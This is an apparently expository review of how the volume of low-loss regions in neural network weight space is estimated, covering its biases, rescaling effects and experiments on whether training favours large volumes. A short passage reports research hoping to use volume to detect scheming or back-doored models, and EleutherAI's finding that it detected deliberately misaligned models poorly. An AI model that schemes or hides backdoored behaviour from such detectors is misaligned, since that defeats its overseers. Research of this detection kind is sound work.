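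Huang and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained to classify images of house numbers with "poisoned" ones, whose loss also rewarded wrong answers on held-out images. Both classified every training image correctly, but in one pair the ordinary network scored 97.1% on new images and the poisoned one 28.2%. The regions around the ordinary networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around the poisoned ones.

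Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights on CIFAR-10. In a network of that size, increasing the radius by 9% in every direction increases the volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude. A systematic error of a few percent in the measured radii would therefore greatly change the volume estimate.

### What straight lines miss

The procedure measures only the part of the low-loss region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region. This part is a star domain, and Scherlis and Belrose call its size the local volume of the network.

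In the two-weight example, a line from (1, 1) in the direction (1, −1) leaves the strip between xy = 0.9 and xy = 1.1 after a distance of 0.45. Fan and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of strip, which gives an area of about 0.24 for the part that straight lines from (1, 1) reach before leaving the strip. The whole strip has infinite area.

Research on physical systems suggests that measuring along random lines can miss almost all of a basin. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) simulated a ring of 83 oscillators, each of which adjusts its rhythm to its two neighbours. The ring settles into one of several patterns, each with its own basin of attraction. They measured how far random lines from a pattern go before they first leave its basin. Nearly all the starting points that led to the pattern were farther from it than these distances. Boxes built from the line distances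 covered no more than 10^−34 of the space, although the basins together fill it.

Most of each basin lies in long, thin "tentacles", so a line from the centre can leave the basin and enter it again farther out. In *The tentacles landscape*, Groisman (2026) proves for a closely related model that the compact part around the pattern holds a vanishing share of the basin's volume as the number of oscillators grows. These results concern basins of attraction, and low-loss regions may be shaped differently. But they show that many consistent measurements along straight lines are not evidence that they account for most of the volume. The distances Zhang and Strogatz measured were tightly clustered, which had earlier made a simple box look like a good approximation.

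Slower methods can reach parts of a region that straight lines from its centre would miss. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, start with a ball of known volume inside the region and run several random walks that never leave the region. Some walks stay close to the centre, while others go farther out. The overlap between one walk and the next gives the ratio of the volumes they explore, and multiplying the ball's volume by these ratios gives the volume of the whole region. In their disordered packings of soft spheres, most of a basin's volume was at distances where only about one point in 10^30 belonged to the basin, so random directions would never have found it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that a similar chain of noisy samplers could check their own estimates more accurately, though much more slowly.

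### Why the estimate is too low even for an ellipsoid

Straight lines from the centre of an ellipsoid reach every point in it, so the average of r^N over all directions gives the exact volume. But with any practical number of directions, the estimate is far too low.

The ellipse with semi-axes of 0.01 and 1, whose area is 0.0314, shows why. In a direction at 45° to the axes, the radius is 0.0141, which on its own would give an area of 0.00063, a fiftieth of the true value. Half of all directions give even less. The average is correct only because it includes the few directions close to the long axis. The 0.64% of directions within 0.57° of that axis contribute half of the area.

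In high dimensions, such directions become too rare to find. For an ellipsoid with semi-axes R₁, …, R_N, the radius in direction u satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + … + u_N²/R_N².

Each uᵢ² is 1/N on average, so unless a few axes dominate the sum, the right-hand side is close to the average of 1/Rᵢ². This makes r² close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. The volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger than the harmonic mean unless all the axes are equal.

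If half of an ellipsoid's N semi-axes are 1 and the other half are 2, the squares of the semi-axes have a harmonic mean of 1.6 and a geometric mean of 2. The volume estimated from the radius in a typical direction is therefore only (1.6/2)^(N/2) times the true volume.

| Number of weights | Typical result as a share of the true volume |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10^−5 |
| 1,000 | 10^−48 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−48,455 |

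With 1,000 weights, most of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions that have about 80% of their squared length along the wide axes. A random direction has about 50%, and the chance of 80% or more is about 10^−50. Even an estimate from 3,000 directions would be about 30 orders of magnitude too low.

If the loss is a parabola, 1/Rᵢ² is proportional to the eigenvalue λᵢ, so a typical radius depends only on the average eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by N. An uncorrected estimate therefore tends to rank minima by their traces, although their true volumes depend on the determinant.

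Outliers can also dominate the estimate. Because the average uses r^N, the longest sampled direction usually outweighs all the others combined, so the estimate nearly equals the largest sample divided by the number of samples. Scherlis and Belrose found that this was already nearly true in a network with 4,810 weights. Fan and colleagues warn that a small region can appear larger than another because one random direction happens to align with a rare flat axis.

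Large overestimates are very unlikely. The samples are all positive and their average is correct in expectation, so by Markov's inequality the chance of overestimating the volume by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m. This makes the estimate a reliable lower bound on the local volume. But comparing two lower bounds does not establish which volume is larger, because the method may miss more of one region than of the other.

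### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the bias by choosing directions that are more likely to be long. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, which stretches it along flat directions and shrinks it along steep ones. They then measure the radius r along Pu and average

r^N / ‖Pu‖^N

instead of r^N. Dividing by ‖Pu‖^N compensates for sampling the flat directions more often, so the estimate is still correct in expectation.

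For the ellipse, a suitable P multiplies components along the short axis by 0.1 and components along the long axis by 10. The direction at 45° becomes (0.0707, 7.07), which has length 7.07 and points almost along the long axis. The ellipse's radius in that direction is 0.707, and π × (0.707/7.07)² is 0.0314, the true area. Every other direction gives the same answer, so one sample is enough.

For an ellipsoidal region, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), but large networks need a substitute that takes less computation. The optimizer Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose use these averages as rough estimates of curvature and stretch the random directions along weights whose averages are small. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, they can tune the method's settings to maximize the estimate.

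Scherlis and Belrose compared several choices of P on the network with 4,810 weights. Adam's averages worked about as well as the diagonal of the Hessian, and both raised the estimate considerably. The full Hessian barely helped, although it would have been the best choice if the region had been an ellipsoid. They suspect that the directions of lowest curvature at the trained weights are slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends farthest. If so, the determinant formula may also be unreliable, because it derives the region's shape entirely from that curvature.

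### Replacing raw volume and loss

Choosing better directions does not help when the volume is infinite. In the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used, several pixels were blank in every held-out image, so the radius was infinite along the weights attached to those pixels.

They therefore weight each part of the region by the initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each weight. Along each direction they replace r^N with an integral of the Gaussian density ρ,

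N · ∫ ρ(w + tu) t^(N−1) dt, from t = 0 to t = r,

which stays finite even if r is infinite. The result is the probability that randomly initialized weights land in the region.

They also define the region by the network's behaviour instead of its loss. A changed network belongs to the region if its output probabilities stay close to those of the original, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over a set of inputs. Their usual limit was 0.01 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). For a prediction with two possible outcomes, this allows a probability of 50% to change to about 57%.

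This measure needs no correct labels, and the divergence is always zero at the starting point, so the measure can describe a network in the middle of training, when the loss is not at a minimum. But it counts only networks whose outputs are close to the original's, and a network with different outputs can fit the data equally well. A small KL volume therefore means that this particular behaviour is rare in weight space, but low loss could still be common, and the low-loss region around the network could still be large.

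### Results for trained networks

Pythia 31M is a small open language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance that randomly drawn weights would match it to within 0.01 nats on a sample of 20 texts is about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

That is nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight, or about 39 bits, which is more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. Part of the excess may come from weights that training moved far from their usual starting values, and part from the method's downward bias. Using Adam's averages raised the estimate by several standard deviations of the uncorrected samples, so the uncorrected method would have needed an impractical number of directions to reach the same value. The remaining error in the corrected estimate is unknown.

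The volume shrank during training. For Pythia, it dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly, with or without the Adam correction. This fits the description-length argument, since a network that has learned more should take more bits to specify.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary and a poisoned version of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The fully trained poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without the Adam correction. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on training images that both networks handled equally well, so finding it did not require the poisoned examples. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the ordinary one only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on held-out images diverged. Poisoning apparently slowed learning at first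 and made the network memorize later.

Pythia's estimated volume grew roughly in proportion to the limit on the KL divergence raised to the power N/2, as it would if the divergence were quadratic with no flat directions. This is only weak evidence against flat directions, because the method would tend to produce the same exponent even if there were many of them. A random direction almost always has some component along the curved axes, which limits the radius in that direction.

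### The hope of detecting hidden behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, back doors and other unwanted behaviour that a model does not show openly. They reason that extra hidden reasoning makes a network more complex, so its volume should be smaller than its visible behaviour would suggest. The poisoned classifier is encouraging, but its hidden defect was a large amount of memorized error rather than hidden reasoning.

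The research group EleutherAI later tested the idea on language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. On average, small random changes to the weights disturbed the misaligned models slightly less than the aligned ones, the opposite of what was expected, and volume was a mediocre predictor of which models were misaligned. Adding random noise to the signals inside the network, instead of to its weights, separated the two groups much better.

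EleutherAI also tried to use volume to detect unusual inputs. It scored each method by the chance that the method rates a random unusual input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious scored 0.380, while the best other method scored 0.762. An earlier EleutherAI study of small networks had found that networks with similar volumes could learn very differently. After these results, the group had no plans to continue the research.

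These tests are evidence against using local volume as a practical detector. They do not show whether schemers occupy little of weight space, because the estimates cover only straight lines around individual networks and may be far too low.

### What rescaling does to local volume

In the two-weight example, the straight-line region around (10, 0.1) has the same area as the one around (1, 1), although its shape is very different. Fan and colleagues prove this and take it as a sign that local volume may be less affected by rescaling than other measures of flatness. They leave open whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

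In general it does not. Rescaling turns straight lines into straight lines and leaves the loss unchanged, so it carries the straight-line region around the original network exactly onto the one around the rescaled network. With n₁ and n₂ weights in the two layers, the region's volume therefore changes by the same factor as that of any small box of weights:

a^(n₁ − n₂).

The local volume stays the same only if the two layers have the same number of weights, as in the two-weight example. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 31,360 weights in the first layer and 400 in the second, excluding biases. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the local volume by 2^30,960, or about 10^9,320. This factor is almost as large as the one Huang and colleagues found between good and bad solutions, even though both networks here compute the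 same function.

An uncorrected estimate can fall when the true volume rises. Suppose the loss is quadratic and each layer of the digit classifier contributes half of the trace. The rescaling divides the first layer's contribution by 4 and multiplies the second's by 4, so the trace grows by a factor of 2.125. Typical radii therefore shrink, and the estimate from a typical sample falls by roughly 5,000 orders of magnitude, while the true volume rises by 9,320 orders of magnitude. For the same reason, an estimate from a limited number of directions can change even when the layers are of equal size and the true volume stays constant.

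**Gaussian measure.** Weighting by the initialization distribution makes the volume finite, but it does not give rescaled copies of a network the same volume. If x and y each follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the straight-line region around (1, 1) has a probability of about 1%. The region around (10, 0.1) has a probability of only about one in 100 million, because it runs from x = 4.4 to x = 20.4, and x is rarely that large. Rescaling the Gaussian along with the weights would restore the 1%, but the actual initialization distribution does not change when the weights are rescaled.

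This dependence is correct for estimating how likely random weights are to land near one particular copy, but misleading for estimating how common the function is, because the prior probability of a function includes all its copies. If training leaves a network's layers uneven, its local volume can be tiny even though its function is common.

**Per-filter scaling.** Huang et al. and Fan et al. measure distances relative to the size of the weights. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one neuron or, in many image networks, a small grid of weights that the network applies across the whole image. Fan et al. multiply each weight's random step by the length of the filter containing that weight. Doubling a layer's weights then also doubles the steps in that layer, so the measured radii stay the same.

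Using the length of the whole filter avoids adaptive sharpness's problem with weights of exactly zero, but it protects only against rescaling whole layers. For example, suppose an output neuron's filter is (3, 4), with length 5, and rescaling one hidden neuron divides the first weight by 10. The filter becomes (0.3, 4), with length 4.01, so steps in the first weight shrink by 20% when they should shrink by 90%.

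Per-filter scaling also changes the quantity being estimated. Recovering the raw volume requires multiplying the scaled volume by the filter length once for every weight, and in the digit classifier this product includes the whole factor of 10^9,320. The scaled volume is useful for comparing how much relative change different networks tolerate, but it does not measure the region's share of weight space or the probability of landing there.

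### Checking a reported volume

A reported volume means little without the following details:

- **Threshold.** For a parabola with a million weights, halving the threshold divides the volume by 10^150,515. The choice can also change which of two regions is larger, as Fan and colleagues found when they trained networks to separate points on interlocking spirals. Very small thresholds cause numerical errors. At a limit of 10^−6 nats, the poisoned ConvNeXt's volume suddenly plummeted because rounding prevented the bisection from converging.
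- **Data.** The report should state which inputs define the region, how many there are, and whether they come from the training set. Adding data usually shrinks the region, and a small sample leaves more weights free to vary.
- **Measure.** Raw volume, Gaussian probability and filter-scaled volume are different quantities. For a Gaussian, the centre and the spread matter as well. A region defined by loss is also not comparable with one defined by KL divergence.
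- **Number of directions.** More directions usually give a larger estimate, so comparisons need the same number for every network. Fan and colleagues found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500, although all the volumes were smaller. It helps to see the individual samples, since a single outlier dominated the uncorrected estimate for the ordinary ConvNeXt.
- **Seeds.** Differences between groups of networks should be larger than the differences between training runs that vary only in their random seed. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with spirals and modular arithmetic, the two were of similar size.
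- **Scaling convention.** A ranking is more convincing if it holds both with and without per-filter scaling. On handwritten digits, Fan and colleagues found the same overall trends without it, but the results varied more from run to run.

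## How to test whether volume predicts what training finds

Using a solution's volume to predict how likely training is to find it assumes that training favours large volumes. This assumption is called the volume hypothesis, but researchers use the name for three different claims, and the same experiment can support one claim and refute another.

- **Sampling version.** Training returns each function with its posterior probability, as if it drew random weights until some of them fitted the training data.
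- **Region version.** Training ends in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the region's size.
- **Majority version.** Most of the weight settings that fit the training data without errors also generalize well.

The majority version does not depend on what training finds. Suppose that 90% of the weight settings that fit the data compute a function with 95% test accuracy, and the other 10% compute one with 60%. Then the majority version is true, but the sampling version is false if training returns the better function only half the time. If instead the worse function has the 90% share and training returns it 90% of the time, the sampling version is true and the majority version is false.

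The sampling and region versions differ because a function's posterior probability counts all the weights that compute it, including those in distant regions, while the weights in a single region can compute many functions.

| Version | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How often training returns each function, and the function's posterior probability | Trained networks differ systematically from random ones that fit the same data |
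| Region | The sizes of the regions where training ends and of the alternatives | Training often ends in regions that hold little of the total volume |
| Majority | The test accuracy of random weights that fit the data | These random solutions do badly on new data |

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) adopt the majority version and contrast it with work by Fan and colleagues and by Scherlis and Belrose, which focuses on the size of low-loss regions. They also argue that volume is a poor basic explanation of generalization, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data as well as on the training set. If someone reversed every label outside the training set of a two-class problem, solutions that had generalized well would generalize badly, though their volume would be unchanged. The majority version is therefore partly a claim about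 how well an architecture suits real data. The sampling version can be tested without knowing the right answers for new inputs.

### Counting the functions that training returns

The most direct way to test the sampling version is to train a network many times and count how often each function results. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network, each starting from new random weights. They stopped each run after the first full pass through the data that left no training errors, then recorded which of two labels the network gave each input in a test set. The share of runs that produced a given list of labels estimates how likely training is to find that function.

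A test set of 100 images has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists. Most never appear, and a million runs cannot measure probabilities far below one in a million.

Randomly drawn weights almost never fit the training data, so Mingard and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, used Gaussian processes to estimate the probabilities. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. Fixing the outputs on the training inputs then gives a distribution for the outputs on the test inputs, without drawing any weights.

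Suppose the outputs for a training input and a test input each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and a positive output means "cat". If the training output must equal 1, the test output has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so the network labels the test input "cat" with probability 91%.

This calculation treats the label as a number that the output has to match. Mingard and colleagues used it for networks trained with squared error. But the posterior in the sampling version requires only the correct label, so the training output can be any positive number. Under that condition, the probability of "cat" on the test input in the example falls to 80%. For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues also required only the correct label. That posterior has no exact formula, so they estimated it with a further approximation, expectation propagation.

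"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" compared the probability that SGD finds a function with that function's estimated posterior probability, using several architectures and data consisting of images of digits and clothes, film reviews and radar signals. SGD, Adam and three other optimizers found functions about as often as the estimated posterior predicted. The posterior varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude across functions that fit the training data, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with high posterior probability, most of which had low error.

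This is the best evidence for the sampling version, but it has gaps. Real layers have finite width. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide layers, but they cite work by Wenzel and colleagues that approximated finite networks by random sampling and found larger differences between trained and Bayesian networks. With cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior only for functions that training had found, so the comparison would miss any function with a high posterior that training never returned. With squared error, they compared only functions that both methods had found.

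### Drawing weights until they fit

Random sampling avoids these approximations when there are very few training examples. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, labels assigned by coin flips are correct for all n examples with probability 2^−n. For 32 examples, that is about one in four billion, so the method cannot handle much larger training sets.

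They drew each weight of LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1, and tested whether the network fit 2 to 32 images from two classes. The network is large enough to fit all of these images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the random draws that fit the training images were much more accurate than linear classifiers and performed about as well as networks trained with SGD.

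This similarity depends on how the networks are compared. Larger weights can lower the loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues divided each layer's weights by their overall length before calculating the loss. They then compared random and trained networks only within the same narrow range of this normalized loss. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most random solutions have a high normalized loss.

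Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free searches on larger training sets. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes to the best network so far. The networks found by both searches generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, but the researchers accept that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that moves in small steps can favor some solutions for reasons other than their volume, and only independent random draws rule this out.

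Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment and found that the starting weights had hindered SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so they produce large outputs. If the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other class by 20, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference is about two billionths, so training nearly stops as soon as the labels are right. Guess and check does not have this problem because the scale of each layer does not affect the labels.

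They compared 2,000 networks from each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard initialization | 96.3% |

With the standard initialization, which adjusts the scale of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random solutions that already fitted the data, further training improved the accuracy of almost all of them. Networks as accurate as those SGD finds must therefore be uncommon among the weights that fit these 16 images, so the sampling version fails here. The majority version has more support, because a typical random solution is right 83% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%.

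Different stopping rules may explain part of the disagreement with Mingard and colleagues. They stopped at the first pass with no training errors, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, which moves the boundary between the classes further from the training examples. But even after a single pass, when the networks trained with SGD had normalized losses similar to those of the random networks, they were still more accurate at the same loss.

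SGD and random solutions can also differ greatly in average accuracy even when their probabilities for each function match closely on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that functions with 96% accuracy hold 1% of the posterior and functions with 82% accuracy hold the other 99%. Random solutions have an average accuracy of about 82%. If SGD returns the better functions 90% of the time, its average is about 95%, although it has changed each function's probability by a factor of less than 100. That factor is barely visible on a plot that covers hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the main influence and SGD's own bias as a correction. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that the correction can determine how accurate the trained network is.

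### How width and depth change the comparison

Changing the size of the network helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD. If a change in size affects random and trained solutions alike, the effect probably comes from the architecture.

When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, SGD became more accurate, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, and the chance that random weights fit the training data did not change. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD's accuracy fell or stayed level. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least when data are this scarce.

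Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check works better with wider networks. They compared networks of different widths at the same normalized loss. Peleg and Hein consider this comparison invalid because dividing by the lengths of the layers affects wide and narrow networks differently. They instead divided a network's output by an estimate of how fast it can change as the input changes. With this normalization, random solutions at a given loss became less accurate as width increased, which reverses the earlier conclusion. Average accuracy over all random solutions is the safer measure because it needs no normalization.

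*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about depth than Peleg and Hein's experiments do. It studies matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices, and proves that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Together, the two results don't establish a general rule about depth, but neither supports the idea that widening a network makes good solutions more common.

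### Counting solutions with a random walk

Guess and check is infeasible for larger datasets. With ten classes and 300 examples, randomly chosen labels would all be correct about once in 10^300 attempts. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a material's states at each energy, can estimate the fraction of networks that fit the data, even when it is this small, without drawing that many networks.

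Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their basic model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They sorted these settings into cells according to accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the test data, and estimated the number of settings in each cell, g:

1. Start with any setting of the weights, and give every cell the same estimated g.
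2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and find the cell of the new setting.
3. Move to the new setting with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay.
4. Multiply the g of the current cell by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and record a visit to the cell.
5. Once the least-visited cell has at least 80% of the average number of visits, erase the visit counts and replace f by its square root.
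6. Repeat until f is almost exactly 1.

Step 3 makes the walk avoid cells with a high estimated count, and step 4 raises the estimate for whichever cell the walk is in. The walk visits all cells equally often only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. For example, suppose we replace the weights with 100 coins. One arrangement has 100 heads, and about 10^29 have 50 heads. Random draws would almost never produce 100 heads, but the walk eventually visits both cells about equally often, and its estimates g for the two cells then differ by a factor of about 10^29.

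The accuracy of a typical random solution is the test accuracy with the highest count among the cells with no training errors. Pakman and colleagues report that the counts fall rapidly on either side of this peak, so almost any random solution would have an accuracy close to the peak.

### Random solutions that beat trained ones

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used this algorithm on a small network with continuous weights that separates the points of a spiral, and found that the most common solutions had very high test accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to more tasks and larger networks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They treat the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as energy, which lets a simulation move all the weights at once. In this analogy, entropy is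 the logarithm of the volume at a given training loss and test accuracy.

They compared the most common solutions with trained networks at the same training loss.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Most common solutions compared with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour spiral | 40 | 116 | Much more accurate |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | 76% accuracy against 68% |
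| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Much more accurate |
| Electronic properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |
| Numerical prediction on a spiral | 250 | About 1 million | No advantage |

Yang and colleagues checked the result for handwritten digits with an ordinary low-temperature simulation, in which the weights move randomly but the loss stays low. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even when comparing moments with almost the same training loss. This supports the estimate that most of the volume at that loss has the higher test accuracy.

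The results support the majority version, and Yang and colleagues take them to explain why training finds solutions that generalize. But the results count against the sampling version. If SGD chose solutions in proportion to volume, its solutions would have been as accurate as the most common ones, and in most of these tasks they were less accurate. Peleg and Hein found the opposite, that SGD was more accurate than sampling by volume would predict.

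Work on grokking, or delayed generalization, gives a possible reason for the lower accuracy of trained networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass instead of a crystal. In this comparison, gradient-based training lowers the loss so quickly that the weights get stuck in solutions that do not generalize, even though solutions that do generalize occupy more volume.

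Even equal accuracy between sampled and trained networks would not establish the sampling version. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled according to volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common optimizer, on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The two kinds of network gave the same answers at first. After both had memorized new noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the trained ones had dropped to about 75%, so the two were different kinds of solutions.

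### Whether more data closes the gap

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why Peleg and Hein found SGD ahead while Yang and colleagues found it behind. To test this, they counted solutions for three networks with binary weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. The table gives test accuracy for the basic network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Gradient descent used all the training images at every step, while SGD used small batches.

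| Dataset | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, gradient descent's lead over random solutions fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. The lead also shrank between 30 and 600 images for the other two networks and on the other dataset, though not always at every step. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

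A shrinking gap in percentage points is weak evidence that random solutions and trained ones are becoming alike, because both accuracies are approaching 100%. With 30 MNIST images, random solutions of the basic network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. This error ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so these results do not show that random solutions will eventually match trained ones.

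These results support a version of the majority claim that depends on the amount of data. Typical solutions that fit 30 images are wrong on most new digits, while those that fit 600 are right on three quarters. The peak in the counts also narrowed as the data increased, which means the solutions that fit the data became more alike in accuracy.

The amount of training data alone cannot explain why the earlier studies disagree. Yang and colleagues used 250 training images of handwritten digits and found that random solutions beat gradient descent by 8 points, while Pakman and colleagues used 300 and found that random solutions trailed it by 8 to 17 points. The studies also used very different networks, one with 362 continuous weights and the others with more than 75,000 binary weights.

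The studies probably also disagree because they count different sets of solutions. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, include every setting of the weights that gives no training errors, even if it barely gets some examples right. Yang and colleagues count only settings with the same low loss as the trained network, and they confine each weight to a fixed range. The network then can't reach low loss just by enlarging its weights, so it has to classify the examples with some confidence. Chiang and colleagues' comparison at equal normalized loss has a similar effect. Both studies that match networks by loss find random solutions about as good as trained ones or better, while both that require only correct labels find them worse.

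If this is the reason, some of SGD's apparent advantage comes from continuing to lower the loss after it classifies every training example correctly. It cannot be the whole reason, because Peleg and Hein found that SGD had an advantage even at the same normalized loss. Anyone who uses volume to predict the result of training should at least measure it at the loss that training reaches.

### Why random solutions can generalize at all

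A theorem by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, supports the majority version for large amounts of data. They consider a ReLU network with D layers of W neurons each, and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings within a bounded range that fit the training data. If a smaller network with d layers of w neurons can compute the correct answers, the random network's error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most about

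wdWD/n,

where n is the number of training examples. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof compares the volume of near-copies of the small network with the volume of bad solutions. A large network can contain the small one by using w neurons in each layer to compute the same function. The other neurons must have almost no effect on these, which restricts roughly w × W incoming weights per layer, but the incoming weights of the other neurons can take almost any value. An enormous number of the large network's settings are therefore near-copies of the small network. A function with an error rate of t fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)^n, so the volume of bad solutions shrinks exponentially as n grows. The near-copies continue to fit, and their volume eventually exceeds that of the bad solutions.

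With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, about 100,000 of the network's 10 million weights need to be restricted. If each must stay within a thousandth of its range, the near-copies fill about 10^−300,000 of weight space. Bad solutions with a 10% error rate fill a smaller share than this only after roughly 7 million examples. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for such a network at the dataset sizes in the experiments, although random solutions may generalize with far fewer examples than the guarantee requires.

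Madhow and Wang also cover training sets with some wrong labels, which the random network must also fit. Their bound grows with the number of wrong labels. They deliberately study a learner that favors no solution over another, so the theorem doesn't show whether SGD behaves like that learner.

### Comparing one region with another

The counts above add up volume from all over weight space, so they do not test the region version. Fan and colleagues tested it by training networks on different amounts of data. They then measured the volume around each network along random straight lines, using only the loss on a small sample. If training favours large regions, networks trained on that sample should occupy larger regions than networks trained on more data.

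This prediction fits the MNIST result described earlier, in which the less accurate networks had larger volumes. The same pattern held at every sample size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST and photographs of house numbers. It held even for networks trained on only 60 MNIST images, which scored 67.5% on new digits, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000.

A network trained on exactly those 60 images may start with a lower loss on them, so its loss can rise further before reaching the cutoff. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because Fan and colleagues found the same order at several cutoffs.

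The prediction sometimes failed on two other tasks: the swiss roll, in which a network separates points on interlocking spirals, and modular arithmetic. Networks trained on enough data had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can have more total volume than one large region. If each region of one kind fills 10^−100 of weight space and each region of another kind fills 10^−120, the second kind has more total volume when there are more than 10^20 times as many of them. Training should then usually end in the second kind. They see some support for this in the modest volume differences on these tasks, which were about as large as those between random seeds.

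The arithmetic is right, but the reply makes the hypothesis hard to test with local volumes. It can explain the result by the region's size if training finds the larger region, or by how many smaller regions there are if training finds one of those. Without an independent estimate of that number, no comparison of individual regions could count against the hypothesis.

The reply also weakens the favourable evidence. Fan and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues before them, found that networks which had learned wrong labels occupied much smaller regions than ordinary networks did. These smaller regions might be so numerous that their total volume exceeds that of the ordinary ones. Very large differences in volume make this less plausible, since a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude would require 10^10,000 times as many regions, but nobody has counted the regions.

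The hypothesis becomes testable again if it concerns total volume. For a small network on the swiss roll, the Wang–Landau method could estimate the total volume at each level of test accuracy. If training ended at a level with little total volume, that would count against the hypothesis, however many regions the volume was spread over. Yang and colleagues' spiral experiment is close to this test, and SGD there ended at a lower accuracy than most of the volume had. Their networks and training sets differ from those of Fan and colleagues, but the result suggests that volume may indeed fail to predict what training finds on spirals.

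Grokking shows how much the choice between local and total volume matters. When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, but local volume fell. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that solutions that generalize have higher entropy. Both findings can be true if these solutions occupy many small regions. Measuring total volume in Fan and colleagues' networks would show whether they do.

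### How far the results reach

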